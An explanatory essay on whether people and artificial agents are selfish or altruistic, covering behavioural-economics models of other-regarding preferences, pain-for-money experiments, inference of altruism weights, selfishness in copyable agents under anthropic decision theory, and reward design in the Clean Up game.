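*Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* retells an example of Sen's that suggests a better test. A guest who would happily take an apple from a full bowl may leave the last one because he doesn't want to appear greedy. He would get the same apple either way, so a simple preference for apples can't explain the difference. Concern for the other guests could, since taking the last apple leaves none for them. To rule that out, we would have to add that everyone else in the house is allergic to apples.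 If he still leaves the last apple when nobody is looking, he is probably following a rule, since neither his reputation nor anyone's welfare seems to explain his choice.

Customs that require harm are a more serious test. If honour requires a man to duel over an insult and he wants to comply, he will fight even if he bears his opponent no ill will and would rather stay at home. An altruist would look for a way out. So norms protect the stranger only if she lives under the right ones. A newcomer to a town where everybody presses might eventually start pressing too.

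Researchers disagree about where this motivation comes from. Heyes (2023) questions the view that people inherit a special psychology for norms, and suggests that general-purpose learning can explain much of it. That dispute doesn't settle whether the desire to comply is ultimate, because people can learn to want something for its own sake. Some accounts of norms don't involve desires at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* notes that theorists are free to propose mental processes that are little like beliefs and desires.

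### Habit and reflex

Gęsiarz and Crockett (2015), in *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior*, suggest that three systems in the brain can produce helpful acts:

- The goal-directed system chooses an act for its predicted consequences.
- The habitual system repeats what led to rewards in the past, even if no reward is now on offer.
- The Pavlovian system produces reflexes that served our ancestors well.

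Only the first requires the person to have an aim. Someone may hold a door open out of habit, without wanting anything for the person behind her.

One way to test whether an act is habitual is to change its effect and see whether the person's behavior changes too. Suppose an engineer rewires the button so that pressing it relieves the stranger's pain, and tells you so. If you had been leaving it alone for her sake, you should now press it, but if you had been doing so from habit, you will tend to keep leaving it alone, at least until you stop to think. Speed alone is not a good sign of habit, because a person who helps immediately, without deliberating, may still be helping in order to achieve something. *Environmental control of social goals* describes research in which a cue brings a rewarding outcome to mind, and the thought of that outcome then prompts the act.

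Reflexes can also occur when there is no harm. In 2012 Fiery Cushman and colleagues asked people to simulate violent acts, such as hitting an experimenter's fake leg with a hammer. Participants knew that nobody would get hurt, but their bodies showed more signs of stress than when they watched someone else do the same thing. Concern for the experimenter can't explain that difference. The result also suggests that reflexes would do little to help the stranger, since pressing a button doesn't look or feel like hitting anyone.

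The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that if habits or reflexes produce some helping, egoism is false. This follows only if egoism is a claim about everything people do. If egoism and altruism are claims about ultimate desires, an act that comes from no ultimate desire is not a counterexample to either. But if some helping is habitual, we can't safely infer from a helpful act that the person had an unselfish desire, or a selfish one.

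### Virtue as part of a good life

Many ancient philosophers would have rejected the choice between your good and the stranger's. *Egoism and altruism* (Kraut, 1998) describes a form of egoism on which a person's good consists largely or entirely in acting virtuously. On this view, you should look after your own interests, but you misunderstand them if you think pressing the button serves them.

The argument depends on the difference between a part of something and a means to it. Cereal is part of breakfast, while a spoon only helps you eat it. Aristotle thought that justice and generosity were parts of a good life, so on his view you are not being generous in order to get some later benefit, such as a good reputation or a quiet conscience. He also held that the best kind of friend benefits you for your sake, and that such friendships are part of living well.

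It is hard to see how this could ground altruism in self-interest. Suppose you spare the stranger only because you want your own life to contain a generous act. If generosity means caring about her for her sake, you haven't been generous, so you don't get the benefit you wanted. You have to care about her first, and the theory then implies that your caring is good for you. At most, it gives a selfish person a reason to try to become someone who cares about others for their sake, much as Gauthier thought it was in a person's interest to become a constrained maximiser.

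So the ancient view changes what self-interest means, and makes a substantive claim that people can dispute. Aristotle would say that a tyrant who gets everything he wants is living badly, whether he knows it or not. Defining self-interest as getting whatever you prefer is an empty change, and it implies that the tyrant is doing very well. But the ancient view also changes the button case, which stipulated that pressing makes your life go 10 units better overall. If acting unjustly is itself bad for you by 10 units or more, the stipulation was wrong and the button never offered you a gain. If it is bad for you by only 4 units, you still gain 6, and a person who never does anything unless it is best for her will press.

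Aristotle avoided this result by holding that treating others well never makes a person worse off. That is hard to believe of a soldier who dies at twenty saving people he hardly knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a more basic objection, that the stranger's pain can by itself be a reason to leave the button alone. It also finds no argument in ancient ethics that concern for others must benefit us to be justified. A person can therefore accept that kindness is part of a good life and still be kind when she expects to lose by it.

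### Mostly selfish people, and people with several motives

The economist Francis Edgeworth made self-interest "the first principle of Economics" in 1881, but he didn't think everyone was purely self-interested. Sen quotes Edgeworth's view that the typical person of the nineteenth century was "an impure egoist, a mixed utilitarian". Sen adds that people also make sacrifices for their families, friends, neighbourhoods and social classes, a concern that falls between concern for oneself and concern for all.

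Kavka's predominant egoism, the view that people are mostly but not wholly selfish, is a modern version of Edgeworth's description. It allows for small sacrifices that bring others large gains, so it can explain why most of Dana's volunteers gave up a dollar for their partners when they could see the consequences. But it fits almost any such result unless someone specifies how large the gain must be relative to the sacrifice.

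According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is more plausible that people differ in how altruistic they are. Some are never altruistic, some are altruistic only when it requires no sacrifice, and many will make sacrifices, from tiny to enormous. The encyclopedia also notes that pure selfishness is as hard to prove as pure altruism, because much of what we do for ourselves affects people we care about. For example, a woman who goes to the dentist may be thinking partly of the family who would have to put up with her toothache.

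A purely altruistic motive may also be weak. A man who is too ill to use his theatre ticket rings the box office so that someone else can have it. He may be thinking only of that person, but he gives up nothing, so the call doesn't show whether he would accept a loss to spare a stranger one twice as large.

A person can also have several motives that are each strong enough on their own. Suppose Anna faces the public button. She expects to lose 12 units from punishment and 15 from guilt, and she counts the stranger's pain at 60% of her own, which gives it a weight of 12. Any one of these outweighs the 10 units she would gain. If an experimenter removes only the punishment or only the guilt, she still won't press. Testing her motives one at a time, he might conclude that none of them matters. He would learn more by removing two at once and seeing whether the third is enough to stop her.

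Now suppose that for Ben each of the three is worth only 4 units. They total 12, so he doesn't press either. If any one were missing, the remaining 8 would be too little to stop him. Ben may truthfully say that he held back partly for the stranger's sake and wanted her to be safe as an end in itself. But he would press if he could do it in secret.

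## Utility functions that include other people

Anna and Ben both leave the public button alone, so someone who saw only that choice couldn't tell that Ben would press in secret. Economists describe such choices with utility functions, which can include other people's outcomes as well as the chooser's own. Writing the motives as formulas lets us work out how strong each must be to stop someone from pressing, and which experiments could tell them apart.

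### Preferences and welfare

If you can rank any two outcomes, and your rankings never go in a circle, an economist can give every outcome a number so that you always prefer the one with the higher number. These numbers are your utility function. They describe what you would choose but not why, so "she maximises her own utility" is as true of a mother who goes hungry to feed her children as of a miser.

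Utility in this sense differs from welfare, because you can get what you prefer without your own life going better. A man may want a former neighbour to recover from an illness, though he has moved abroad and will never hear how she is. If she dies, he doesn't get what he wanted, but it is hard to see how his life has become worse. Similarly, Sen's committed person can choose against her own welfare and still choose the outcome with the highest utility. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would also have a utility function, but perhaps no welfare.

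Anyone who puts another person into a utility function has to decide whether to count that person's welfare or preferences. Suppose Ruth has £100 to spend on her father. A warm coat would do him the most good, but he would rather she paid for his grandson's school trip. Ruth buys the coat if she counts his welfare and pays for the trip if she counts his preferences. But if she adds up the whole family's preferences, she counts the trip twice, once for the boy and once for his grandfather. Counting preferences also gives weight to cruel ones. If enough sadists wanted a stranger to suffer, Ruth would have a reason to hurt the stranger, even if none of them would ever find out.

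Preferences can also refer to each other. Suppose your utility is your own payoff *x* plus λ times your friend's utility, and hers is her payoff *y* plus λ times yours. Substituting one formula into the other gives

*U* = (*x* + λ*y*)/(1 − λ²).

If λ is between 0 and 1, you rank outcomes as you would if you added λ times her payoff, rather than λ times her utility, to your own payoff. At λ = 1 the formula breaks down, because each utility contains the whole of the other. Economists usually avoid this by including only payoffs.

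### Three ways to include someone else

The simplest formula is a weighted sum of your own payoff and the other person's:

*U* = *x* + λ*y*.

The altruism weight λ is how much you value a unit of her welfare relative to a unit of your own. Pressing the button is worth 10 − 20λ to you, so you hold back when λ is at least 0.5. If λ is negative, you want her to do badly. At −0.5, pressing is worth 20 to you, and you would sacrifice up to 10 units of your own welfare to press the button even if it gave you nothing. In real experiments, payoffs are usually sums of money, so λ also reflects your guess about what a pound is worth to the other person.

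This formula poorly predicts what people do in the dictator game, in which one person divides some money with another who has no say. It predicts that you will keep everything if λ is below 1 and give everything away if λ is above 1. In 2011, Christoph Engel combined the results of more than a hundred such experiments and found that people gave about 28% on average. About 36% gave nothing, about 17% gave exactly half, and many gave some other amount. The formula fits better if each extra pound matters less to a person than the one before.

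In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that people dislike inequality. For two people, their formula is

*U* = *x* − α × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β × max(*x* − *y*, 0).

Here α is how much you mind each unit by which you are behind, and β is how much you mind each unit by which you are ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is less than 1 and no greater than α. If you and the stranger both start at 0, pressing puts you 30 units ahead of her and is worth 10 − 30β to you, so you hold back when β is at least one third.

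But suppose the stranger starts 30 units better off than you. Pressing the button now leaves you both at 10, so someone who dislikes inequality will press it, and if she minds being behind, she would press it even for no gain. Someone with a λ of 0.5 or more would still not press. Dislike of inequality therefore gives little protection to a stranger who is better off than the person at the button. It also doesn't fully explain people's choices, because Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin found in 2002 that people sometimes prefer a larger total to a more equal division.

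The third formula is for people who value giving itself. In papers published in 1989 and 1990, the economist James Andreoni described a donor whose utility depends on three things:

*U* = *u*(*x*, *G*, *d*),

where *x* is what she keeps, *G* is the total that the cause receives from everyone, and *d* is her own donation. If only *x* and *G* matter to her, Andreoni called her a pure altruist. If *d* matters as well, she gets what he called a "warm glow" from giving. In the button case, you could get a similar glow from sparing the stranger. If it doesn't depend on the size of the harm, you hold back when the glow is worth at least 10, whether the stranger would lose 20 units or 2.

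### Wanting it done, or wanting to have done it

We can test whether a donor cares about the recipient's total or about her own gift by moving some of her money to the recipient before she decides how much to give. Suppose Clara's utility is 3 ln *x* + ln *G* and David's is 5 ln *x* + ln *d*, where *x* is the money the donor keeps, *G* is the recipient's total, and *d* is David's gift. The natural logarithm, ln, makes each extra dollar matter less than the last. Each donor has $18 and a separate recipient who has $2. Clara gives $3 because she wants her recipient to end up with $5, and David gives $3 because he wants to give away a sixth of his money. The table shows what happens if we first move $3 from each donor to their recipient.

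| Donor | Gift starting from $18 and $2 | Gift starting from $15 and $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clara, who cares about what the recipient gets | $3 | $0 |
| David, who cares about what he gives | $3 | $2.50 |

Economists call this fall in giving "crowding out". It is complete for Clara and about 17% for David.

Gary Bolton and Elena Katok ran a dictator game with these starting amounts in 1998 and found crowding out of about 74%. Andreoni had found about 72% in a 1993 experiment on contributions to a shared fund. If people cared only about the outcome, crowding out should have been 100%, so people apparently also valued giving itself.

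The size of the effect depends on what people think has happened. In 2005 Catherine Eckel, Philip Grossman and Rachel Johnston used a similar design with charities. When they simply presented the starting amounts, there was almost no crowding out. When they explained that they had taxed the donors to fund the charity, crowding out was almost complete. Perhaps the donors in the second group thought of the tax as money they had already given.

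Crumpler and Grossman tested warm glow more directly in 2008. The experimenters reduced their own contribution to a charity by a dollar for every dollar a participant gave, so the charity received the same amount regardless. About 57% of participants still donated, and participants gave about 20% of their money on average. Someone who cared only about the charity's income would have had no reason to give, though some donors may have misunderstood the rules or wanted to save the experimenters money.

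Warm glow may still be a small part of why people give. In 2017 Mark Ottoni-Wilhelm, Lise Vesterlund and Huan Xie measured crowding out at low and high levels of giving by others. Crowding out was weaker when others gave more. This would be expected if donors cared about both the total and their own gift, because adding to a large total achieves less. But the researchers estimated that concern for the total explained most of the giving.

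Even complete crowding out wouldn't show that donors are altruists in the psychological sense. If a child's hardship upsets you and you give so that you can stop thinking about it, a gift from somebody else will do just as well, and crowding out will be complete. A warm glow isn't necessarily selfish either, since a person may value giving because she thinks it is her duty. These experiments separate concern for what happens from concern for one's own part in it, but either can be egoistic or not.

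### What refusing to press reveals

At the button, let *g* be the guilt you expect, *c* the chance that someone catches you, and *F* the penalty. If these costs simply add up, you hold back when

20λ + *g* + *cF* ≥ 10.

An observer can infer from your refusal only that the left side is at least 10. A λ of 0.5, a guilt cost of 10 or an expected penalty of 10 would each be enough, as would many combinations. This is an identification problem, meaning that different values of the unknowns would produce the same behaviour.

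The table shows what five people, each with only one motive, would do in different cases. In the last column, someone else is about to press a button that would harm the stranger by 20 units, and you can secretly give up 10 units to stop them. You will forget it immediately afterwards.

| Only motive | Secret press | Secret press, forgotten at once | Public press, harm of 2 | Stopping someone else |
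|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ of 0.6 | Holds back | Holds back | Presses | Pays |
| Fixed guilt of 12 | Holds back | Presses | Holds back | Doesn't pay |
| Guilt of 0.6 per unit of harm | Holds back | Presses | Presses | Doesn't pay |
| Expected penalty of 12 | Presses | Presses | Holds back | Doesn't pay |
| A strict rule against harming people | Holds back | Holds back | Holds back | Doesn't pay |

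No two rows are the same, so in principle we could tell which of these people we were dealing with. For people with several motives, it is more useful to raise the gain until they press. Anna presses when the gain exceeds 39 in public, 27 in secret and 12 if she will forget. Avoiding the penalty is therefore worth 12 to her (39 − 27) and avoiding the guilt is worth 15 (27 − 12). The remaining 12 is her concern for the stranger.

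That last step assumes that all her guilt comes later. Suppose instead that the thought of the stranger's pain distresses her while she decides, by 0.6 units for each unit of harm, and that she would also feel this about harm she could prevent. In every column, she would then make the same choice as the person with a λ of 0.6. Someone committed to a principle of preventing harm could also make those choices. Forgetting can't distinguish these motives, because they all act before the choice.

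### Money for shocks

*Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making* (Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment that varied the gain and the harm, using real money and real pain. This seems to be the experiment Fradera described. According to Oxford University's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others*, the researchers randomly assigned 160 adults to 80 pairs, each with a decider and a receiver who never learned who the other was. They adjusted the electric shocks to each person's pain threshold. The decider then sat alone at a computer and made 150 to 160 choices, such as between 7 shocks for £10 and 10 shocks for £15. The decider always received the money, but the receiver would get the shocks in half the choices and the decider in the other half. The researchers carried out one of the choices at the end, and deciders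 knew that their decisions would stay secret.

| Average price per shock | Shocks to the decider | Shocks to the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Money given up to prevent a shock | 20p | 40p |
| Money required to add a shock | 30p | 50p |

Dividing the second column by the first suggests that the deciders weighted a stranger's pain 1.7 to 2 times as heavily as their own. Researchers call this "hyperaltruism". But when the same people could give some of their winnings to charity, they gave only 20% on average, so they weren't very generous with money despite their high λ for pain.

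Crockett's team summarised each person's choices with a harm-aversion parameter, κ. If the more harmful option brings *m* extra pounds and *s* extra shocks, its value is

*V* = (1 − κ)*m* − κ*s*.

The person is indifferent when each shock brings κ/(1 − κ) pounds. A price of 20p therefore corresponds to a κ of about 0.17, and a price of 40p to about 0.29. Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018) point out in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* that κ is an exchange rate, so a higher value could mean that the person minds the pain more or values the money less.

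Brain scans supported the second explanation. In a later study that Yu and colleagues describe, Crockett's team found no brain region where hyperaltruism was linked to a stronger response to other people's pain than to one's own. But in more hyperaltruistic people, the dorsal striatum, which responds to profit, reacted less to money from shocking others than to money from shocking themselves. If something similar happened at the button, the gain of 10 might feel like a gain of 2, and a λ of 0.1 would be enough to stop you.

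*Social redistribution of pain and money* suggests that people may be especially reluctant to profit from another person's pain. When participants divided shocks with someone else and no profit was involved, 15 of 47 kept more than half the shocks for themselves. In Crockett's experiment, where deciders could profit, over half were hyperaltruistic.

However, this reluctance doesn't easily explain what Volz, Welborn and colleagues found in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making* (2017). In their experiment, 63 people accepted or rejected offers of money in return for shocks. The money and the shocks could each go to the participant or to another person. As in Crockett's experiment, people accepted fewer offers when they would get the money and the other person the shocks than when they would get both. But they accepted about as few when the other person would get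 both the money and the shocks. Perhaps they were cautious about choosing pain for someone else, whoever profited.

The participants were least willing to take shocks themselves so that the other person could have the money. Those most reluctant to shock others for profit were no more willing than the rest to make this sacrifice. A single λ for each person can't account for that, and the "hyperaltruistic" participants were evidently not putting the other person first in general.

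Other studies have also found the effect in some conditions but not in others:

- *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* used imaginary shocks. People chose the less harmful option in 46% of trials when a stranger would get the shocks and in 37% when they would get them themselves.
- Zhang, Ni and Li (2025), in *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, found the effect among 80 people who could gain money. It disappeared when the same people could instead avoid losing money.
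- In *Avoiding Pain to Others Motivates Effortful Prosocial Behavior*, people paid with physical effort instead of money. They worked about as hard to spare a stranger pain as to spare themselves, which is generous but not hyperaltruistic.

It is therefore safer to conclude that many people dislike hurting strangers for money than that they value strangers' welfare above their own. Secrecy makes fear of punishment an unlikely explanation, but the deciders could still have been avoiding guilt. The comparison with pain to oneself is also essential. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, the antidepressant citalopram made people more reluctant to shock both others and themselves, and the gap between the two didn't change. If the researchers had looked only at the shocks to others, they might have concluded that the drug made people more altruistic.

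### Inferring λ by changing partners

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a way to infer how altruistic agents are by observing them with different partners. Their method is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program uses agents' behavior to infer what they want. They assume that each agent's total reward is its own private reward plus λ times the average private reward of the others in its group. With two agents, this is the weighted sum, which researchers also use to train artificial agents.

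To see why changing partners helps, suppose a cook called Mara often passes ingredients to her partner. From how consistently she does it, we estimate that passing is worth 6 units to her. She may like passing things, or she may care about her partner, who gains 10 units each time. If *a* is what Mara gets from it herself, then

*a* + 10λ = 6.

Both *a* = 6 with λ = 0 and *a* = 1 with λ = 0.5 fit this observation. Suppose we then pair her with someone who gains only 2 units, and find that passing is worth 2 units to her. Then *a* + 2λ = 2, and only *a* = 1 with λ = 0.5 fits both observations.

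In practice, we don't know what the partners gain either, and have to infer it from their behaviour. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that observing each agent in two groups is enough if the groups differ sufficiently in how the other members' actions change what happens next. We can then recover every λ exactly, and every private reward except for a constant that doesn't affect choices.

The proof assumes perfect data and agents that respond to each other by choosing better options more often, but not always. For limited data, Villin and Dimitrakakis developed a method that first estimates how each agent behaves, then looks for rewards that would make this behaviour nearly the best available. They tested it on simulated agents in randomly generated games and scaled the errors so that random guessing would have an error of 1. The error in λ was 0.024 with data from four different groups and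 0.352 with the same amount of data from only one. Two existing methods, using data from one group, had errors of 0.855 and 3.313, so the second did much worse than random guessing.

In a second test, three simulated chefs, all either selfish or slightly hostile, worked two at a time. Villin and Dimitrakakis used the inferred rewards to build an artificial partner whose λ they could set. With their method, a higher λ made the partner more helpful. One of the older methods inferred the chef's rewards incorrectly, so a higher λ did not make the partner more helpful, and the chef sometimes ended up worse off.

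These results depend on two strong assumptions. The agents must know one another's private rewards, since otherwise we might mistake ignorance of what a partner wants for indifference. Each agent must also have the same λ for every partner. If Mara likes her first partner more than her second, we have two equations with three unknowns, and changing partners no longer lets us solve for them. Batson's students were much more willing to help Elaine when she seemed similar to them, so the second assumption is doubtful for humans. Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that both assumptions are simplifications.

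Even if the assumptions about knowledge and partners held, we couldn't use the method to distinguish concern from guilt. If Mara felt half a unit of guilt for every unit her partner missed out on, she would behave just like someone with a λ of 0.5. We would see a difference only if she found another way to get rid of the guilt.

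## What a selfish preference is when an agent can be copied

In the formula *U* = *x* + λ*y*, your own payoff *x* needs explaining as well as the altruism weight λ, though usually only λ seems to. The formula works only if something settles which payoff is yours. Suppose you had a complete description of the world, listing every person and everything that happens to them. You could learn that the person in room 1 has toothache and the person in room 2 doesn't, but not which of them you are, just as you can't find yourself on a map without a "you are here" dot. A utility function that ranks such descriptions can't give your payoff a special role unless something specifies which person you are.

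Preferences that refer to "me", "here" or "now" are called indexical preferences. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, gives the example of two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong". They state their preference in the same words, but if they live in different countries, they want different things. Two selfish people who each want "everything for me" disagree in the same way. Two people who want everybody to be free from pain want the same thing, because each can state the preference without mentioning herself.

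You could replace "me" with a description that fits only you, such as your date of birth and the scar on your knee. But an exact copy of you would fit the same description, so it would no longer identify one person. Nobody can yet copy a person exactly, but anybody can copy a computer program.

### Three designs for a selfish agent

In *Where do selfish values come from?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked how one would build a selfish agent, hoping that the answer would shed light on human selfishness. He listed three designs:

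- A perception-based agent cares about what it will itself perceive. AIXI, a theoretical learning agent that tries to maximise the rewards it receives, is the standard example.
- A fixed-description agent cares about whoever fits a detailed description of it, which its designers put into its utility function when they made it.
- A narrowing agent starts out caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

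Dai tested the perception-based design by supposing that someone is about to copy the agent. Afterwards, one of the copies will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, the agent can look forward to being either of them. If it treats the two as equally likely, giving the 2 units away is worth 1 to it, and keeping the 1 unit is worth only a half. It therefore wants the chooser to give. But once it is the chooser, it will perceive only its own pleasure, so it keeps the 1 unit. (AIXI itself may not even understand the choice. As one of Dai's readers pointed out, it considers only worlds that a computer program could produce, and no program could produce AIXI.)

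The narrowing agent changes its mind too. Before the copying, it cares about both future copies, since both will have made all the observations it has made so far. But the chooser has received an offer that the other copy hasn't, so it stops caring about the other copy and keeps the 1 unit.

The fixed-description agent's preferences don't change when it is copied. If the description fits both copies, the agent cares about both before and after the copying, and gives the 2 units away. If the description fits only the copy with the original body, both copies will want that one to do well. The duplicate will then give up its own pleasure for the original's sake, which isn't what we usually mean by selfishness.

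Dai calls the perception-based and narrowing designs reflectively inconsistent, because an agent of either kind would rewrite itself if it could. He also thinks both would refuse to pay in a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. Omega, the perfect predictor, tosses a coin. On tails it asks you for some money, and on heads it gives you a much larger sum, but only if it predicts you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, you want to be someone who pays, but once you have seen tails, you gain nothing by paying.

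Dai had earlier proposed updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to follow the policy that looked best before it observed anything. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, presents it as a solution to having desires that conflict over time. An updateless agent pays Omega. It can care more about one copy than another, but only if it did so from the start, not because it has found out which one it is. *Another attempt to explain UDT* describes you as "all your copies at once" until you learn which copy you are.

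Dai doubts that people are born as fixed-description agents, since nobody's brain contains a detailed description of herself at birth. One of his readers replied that a brain doesn't need a description if it can point to itself. Similarly, the same instruction to open the first file on "this computer" picks out a different file on each machine. This seems a good account of how people can be selfish, but it doesn't make selfishness consistent. If you copy an agent that points to itself, you get two agents that point to different people, like the two nationalists.

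A narrowing agent that could rewrite itself would freeze its current values to stop them narrowing further. But Dai suggests that a person might decide the narrowing had been a mistake and go back to caring about the people she used to care about. If she went back to the values she had before her first observation, she would no longer be selfish. This leads from selfishness to altruism only because Dai supposed, as an illustration, that the agent began by caring about everyone. A person who began life caring only about her own comfort would go back to that.

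### A ticket that pays on tails

Whether copies care about each other can also affect how they gamble. In one version of Armstrong's main example, a machine tosses a fair coin and creates one copy of an agent on heads or two on tails, in separate but identical rooms. It offers each copy a ticket that costs *x* and pays 1 if the coin landed tails. The copies know all this, but they can't see the coin or find out whether another copy exists. If the coin landed tails, either both copies buy or neither does, because they are identical and face the same choice.

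Suppose that each copy wants the total gain of all copies to be as large as possible. On heads, one copy loses *x*. On tails, two copies gain 1 − *x* each. Buying is therefore worth

½ × (−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 1.5*x*,

which is positive when *x* is below 2/3.

Now suppose that they care about the average gain. The tails result no longer counts double, because the average of two equal gains is the same as one of them. Buying is worth

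½ × (−*x*) + ½ × (1 − *x*) = 0.5 − *x*,

which is positive when *x* is below 1/2.

At a price of 0.6, copies who care about the total buy the ticket, since buying it is worth 0.1 to them, and copies who care about the average refuse it, since buying it is worth −0.1 to them. They choose differently only because they want different things. They agree about all the facts, including that the coin was fair, whereas we usually assume that people who disagree about a bet disagree about the odds.

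Philosophers have long argued about what a copy in this position should believe. Some say the probability of tails is still 1/2, because the copy always knew it would find itself in a room. Others say it is 2/3, because two of the three situations it could be in follow tails. Armstrong avoids the argument by using only the coin's ordinary odds and asking what each kind of agent would want all its copies to do.

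When the copies care about an average, their limit depends on who else is included in it. If they include ten bystanders whom the ticket doesn't affect, the limit rises from 0.5 to about 0.65. With a very large number of bystanders it approaches 2/3, because one extra copy hardly changes the number of people in the average.

### What a selfish copy would pay

Knowing that a copy cares only about its own gain isn't enough to work out what it should pay for the ticket, because the coin also affects who exists. Armstrong calls the two possible copies Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. On heads, the machine creates only one of them, and each is equally likely. He distinguishes two kinds of selfishness. If Sleeping Beauty is physically selfish, she cares only about the person with her own body, so a world without that person is worth 0 to her. If she is psychologically selfish, she ignores Snow White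 when both exist, but counts Snow White as herself when only Snow White exists, because they have exactly the same mind. The table shows how much buying the ticket is worth to each kind of Sleeping Beauty.

| World | Probability | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −*x* |
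| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |
| Expected value | | 0.5 − 0.75*x* | 0.5 − *x* |
| Buys when *x* is below | | 2/3 | 1/2 |

An earlier version of Armstrong's paper gave only one limit for selfish copies, 1/2, because he thought their situation was equivalent to that of copies who care about the average. In *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, a forum writer called Beluga argued for 2/3 instead. Beluga imagined that each of the two rooms contains a gnome, who was there before the coin toss and will adopt the goals of anyone who appears in its room. The gnome is certain to see someone if the coin lands tails and has an even chance if it lands heads. A gnome that sees someone should therefore put the probability of tails at 2/3 and advise a selfish person to pay up to that. Nobody disputes the gnome's odds, because its existence never depended on the coin.

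One objection is that the gnome's reasoning gives bad advice to copies who aren't selfish. It would tell copies who care about the total to pay up to 4/5, and copies who care about the average to pay up to 2/3. Both limits are too high. For example, if copies who care about the total paid 0.75 each, they would expect to lose 0.125 between them. The gnome goes wrong here because it ignores the possibility that it might have been in the empty room. That possibility matters to a gnome that shares the copies' concern for the total, because even from an empty room it would care if the person next door lost money. A gnome advising a selfish person can safely ignore the possibility, because in an empty room it would have nobody to be selfish for.

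Beluga's argument seems right about physically selfish copies, and Armstrong's 2017 version agrees. The argument doesn't refute the lower limit for psychologically selfish copies, because their gnome would have a reason to care about the person next door. But their preferences are odd, because if having the same mind makes Snow White count as Sleeping Beauty on heads, it is hard to see why it doesn't on tails. They also behave oddly when they learn who they are. Suppose a psychologically selfish copy refuses the ticket at 0.6 and then learns that she is Sleeping Beauty. She can now rule out the world in which only Snow White exists, which makes tails twice as likely as heads, so she wants the ticket. She would also want it if she learned that she was Snow White. So unless she ignores what she learns, she is refusing a ticket that she knows she would want once she learned her name, whichever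 it was.

Armstrong concludes that selfishness is "not a stable concept" and that agents who can change their definition of it will have a reason to do so.

Physically selfish copies and copies who care about the total have the same limit, so someone who saw a copy buy the ticket at 0.6 couldn't tell whether it cared about anyone else. Dai's choice would tell them apart, because a copy who cared about the total would give the other copy 2 units instead of keeping 1.

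### Promising to be fair to your copies

Suppose someone will copy you tonight. Tomorrow one of the copies will find a button that gives it 10 units and makes the other copy lose 20. If you think you are equally likely to be either, you face the odds that Harsanyi's impartial chooser only imagines, so tonight you want to stop either copy from pressing it. But the copy who finds the button will gain 10 by pressing it, and will want to break any promise you made.

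Armstrong mentions several ways to make a commitment binding, such as putting money in escrow, promising in public or changing your own motives. But his principle that agents can commit themselves in advance makes an exception for future selves with different preferences, and selfish copies have different preferences from each other. He therefore needs another principle to work out what they should do. He defends it partly as a deal that would benefit all selfish agents if they all kept to it.

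Some selfish agents wouldn't want their copies treated equally, even before the copying happens. If you care only about your present body and know which copy will have it, you will try to stop the duplicate from pressing while leaving yourself free to press. The copies in the ticket example can't have promised anything, because they didn't exist before the toss. Armstrong thinks they should act as they would if an earlier self had made the decision for them, but a selfish copy could fairly object that nobody made a promise for her to keep.

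Copies can sometimes cooperate without promises or concern for each other. Suppose both copies have to choose between keeping 1 unit and giving the other copy 2. If both give, each gets 2, and if both keep, each gets 1. If only one gives, that copy gets nothing and the other gets 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. According to causal decision theory, which counts only what your choice causes, you should keep the 1 unit, because your choice has no effect on the other copy's. But if you expect an exact copy of yourself to choose whatever you choose, you do better by giving.

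Armstrong extends this reasoning to agents who aren't copies. He looks for self-fulfilling beliefs about how two agents' choices are connected, meaning beliefs that come true if both agents hold them. If both believe they will choose alike, each gives, and the belief is true. If both believe they will choose differently, each keeps, hoping to get 3, and the belief is false. In his anthropic decision theory, an agent acts on a self-fulfilling belief with anyone who would do the same. A selfish agent could therefore cooperate with a stranger who reasons as she does, much as Gauthier's constrained maximisers cooperate when they recognise each other. But two different agents may disagree about who should get most of the benefit, and Armstrong leaves that problem open.

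This doesn't protect the stranger in the original button case, because she has no choice to make and nothing to offer in return. Your promise to your copies doesn't protect her either. If tomorrow's button would harm her instead of your other copy, you have an even chance of gaining 10 and no chance of being harmed. Pressing is then worth 5 to you tonight, so you would want whichever copy finds the button to press it.

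## Training artificial agents to weigh others' outcomes

A selfish agent's deals with its own copies don't protect outsiders, so a designer who wants an artificial agent to avoid harming outsiders may try to train it to take their outcomes into account. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the designer writes the reward function and can add a term for how well others do. Researchers have mostly tried this in simple computer games.

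### Who cleans the river?

In a game called Clean Up, several agents share a grid with apples and a river. An agent gets 1 point for each apple it eats. Waste builds up in the river, and when there is too much of it, apples stop growing. Any agent can clean the river, but cleaning earns no points.

Suppose a spell of cleaning makes ten more apples grow, which five agents share equally. Each apple is worth one point, and the cleaner could have eaten three apples in the same time. The cleaner gives up 3 points and gets 2 back, so it loses 1 point while the other four gain 8 in total. An agent that values only its own points should leave the cleaning to others, but if all five do so, the apples run out. If an agent has an altruism weight of λ, meaning it values each point another agent gains at λ of its own, cleaning is worth 8λ − 1 to it, so it should clean when λ is at least one eighth.

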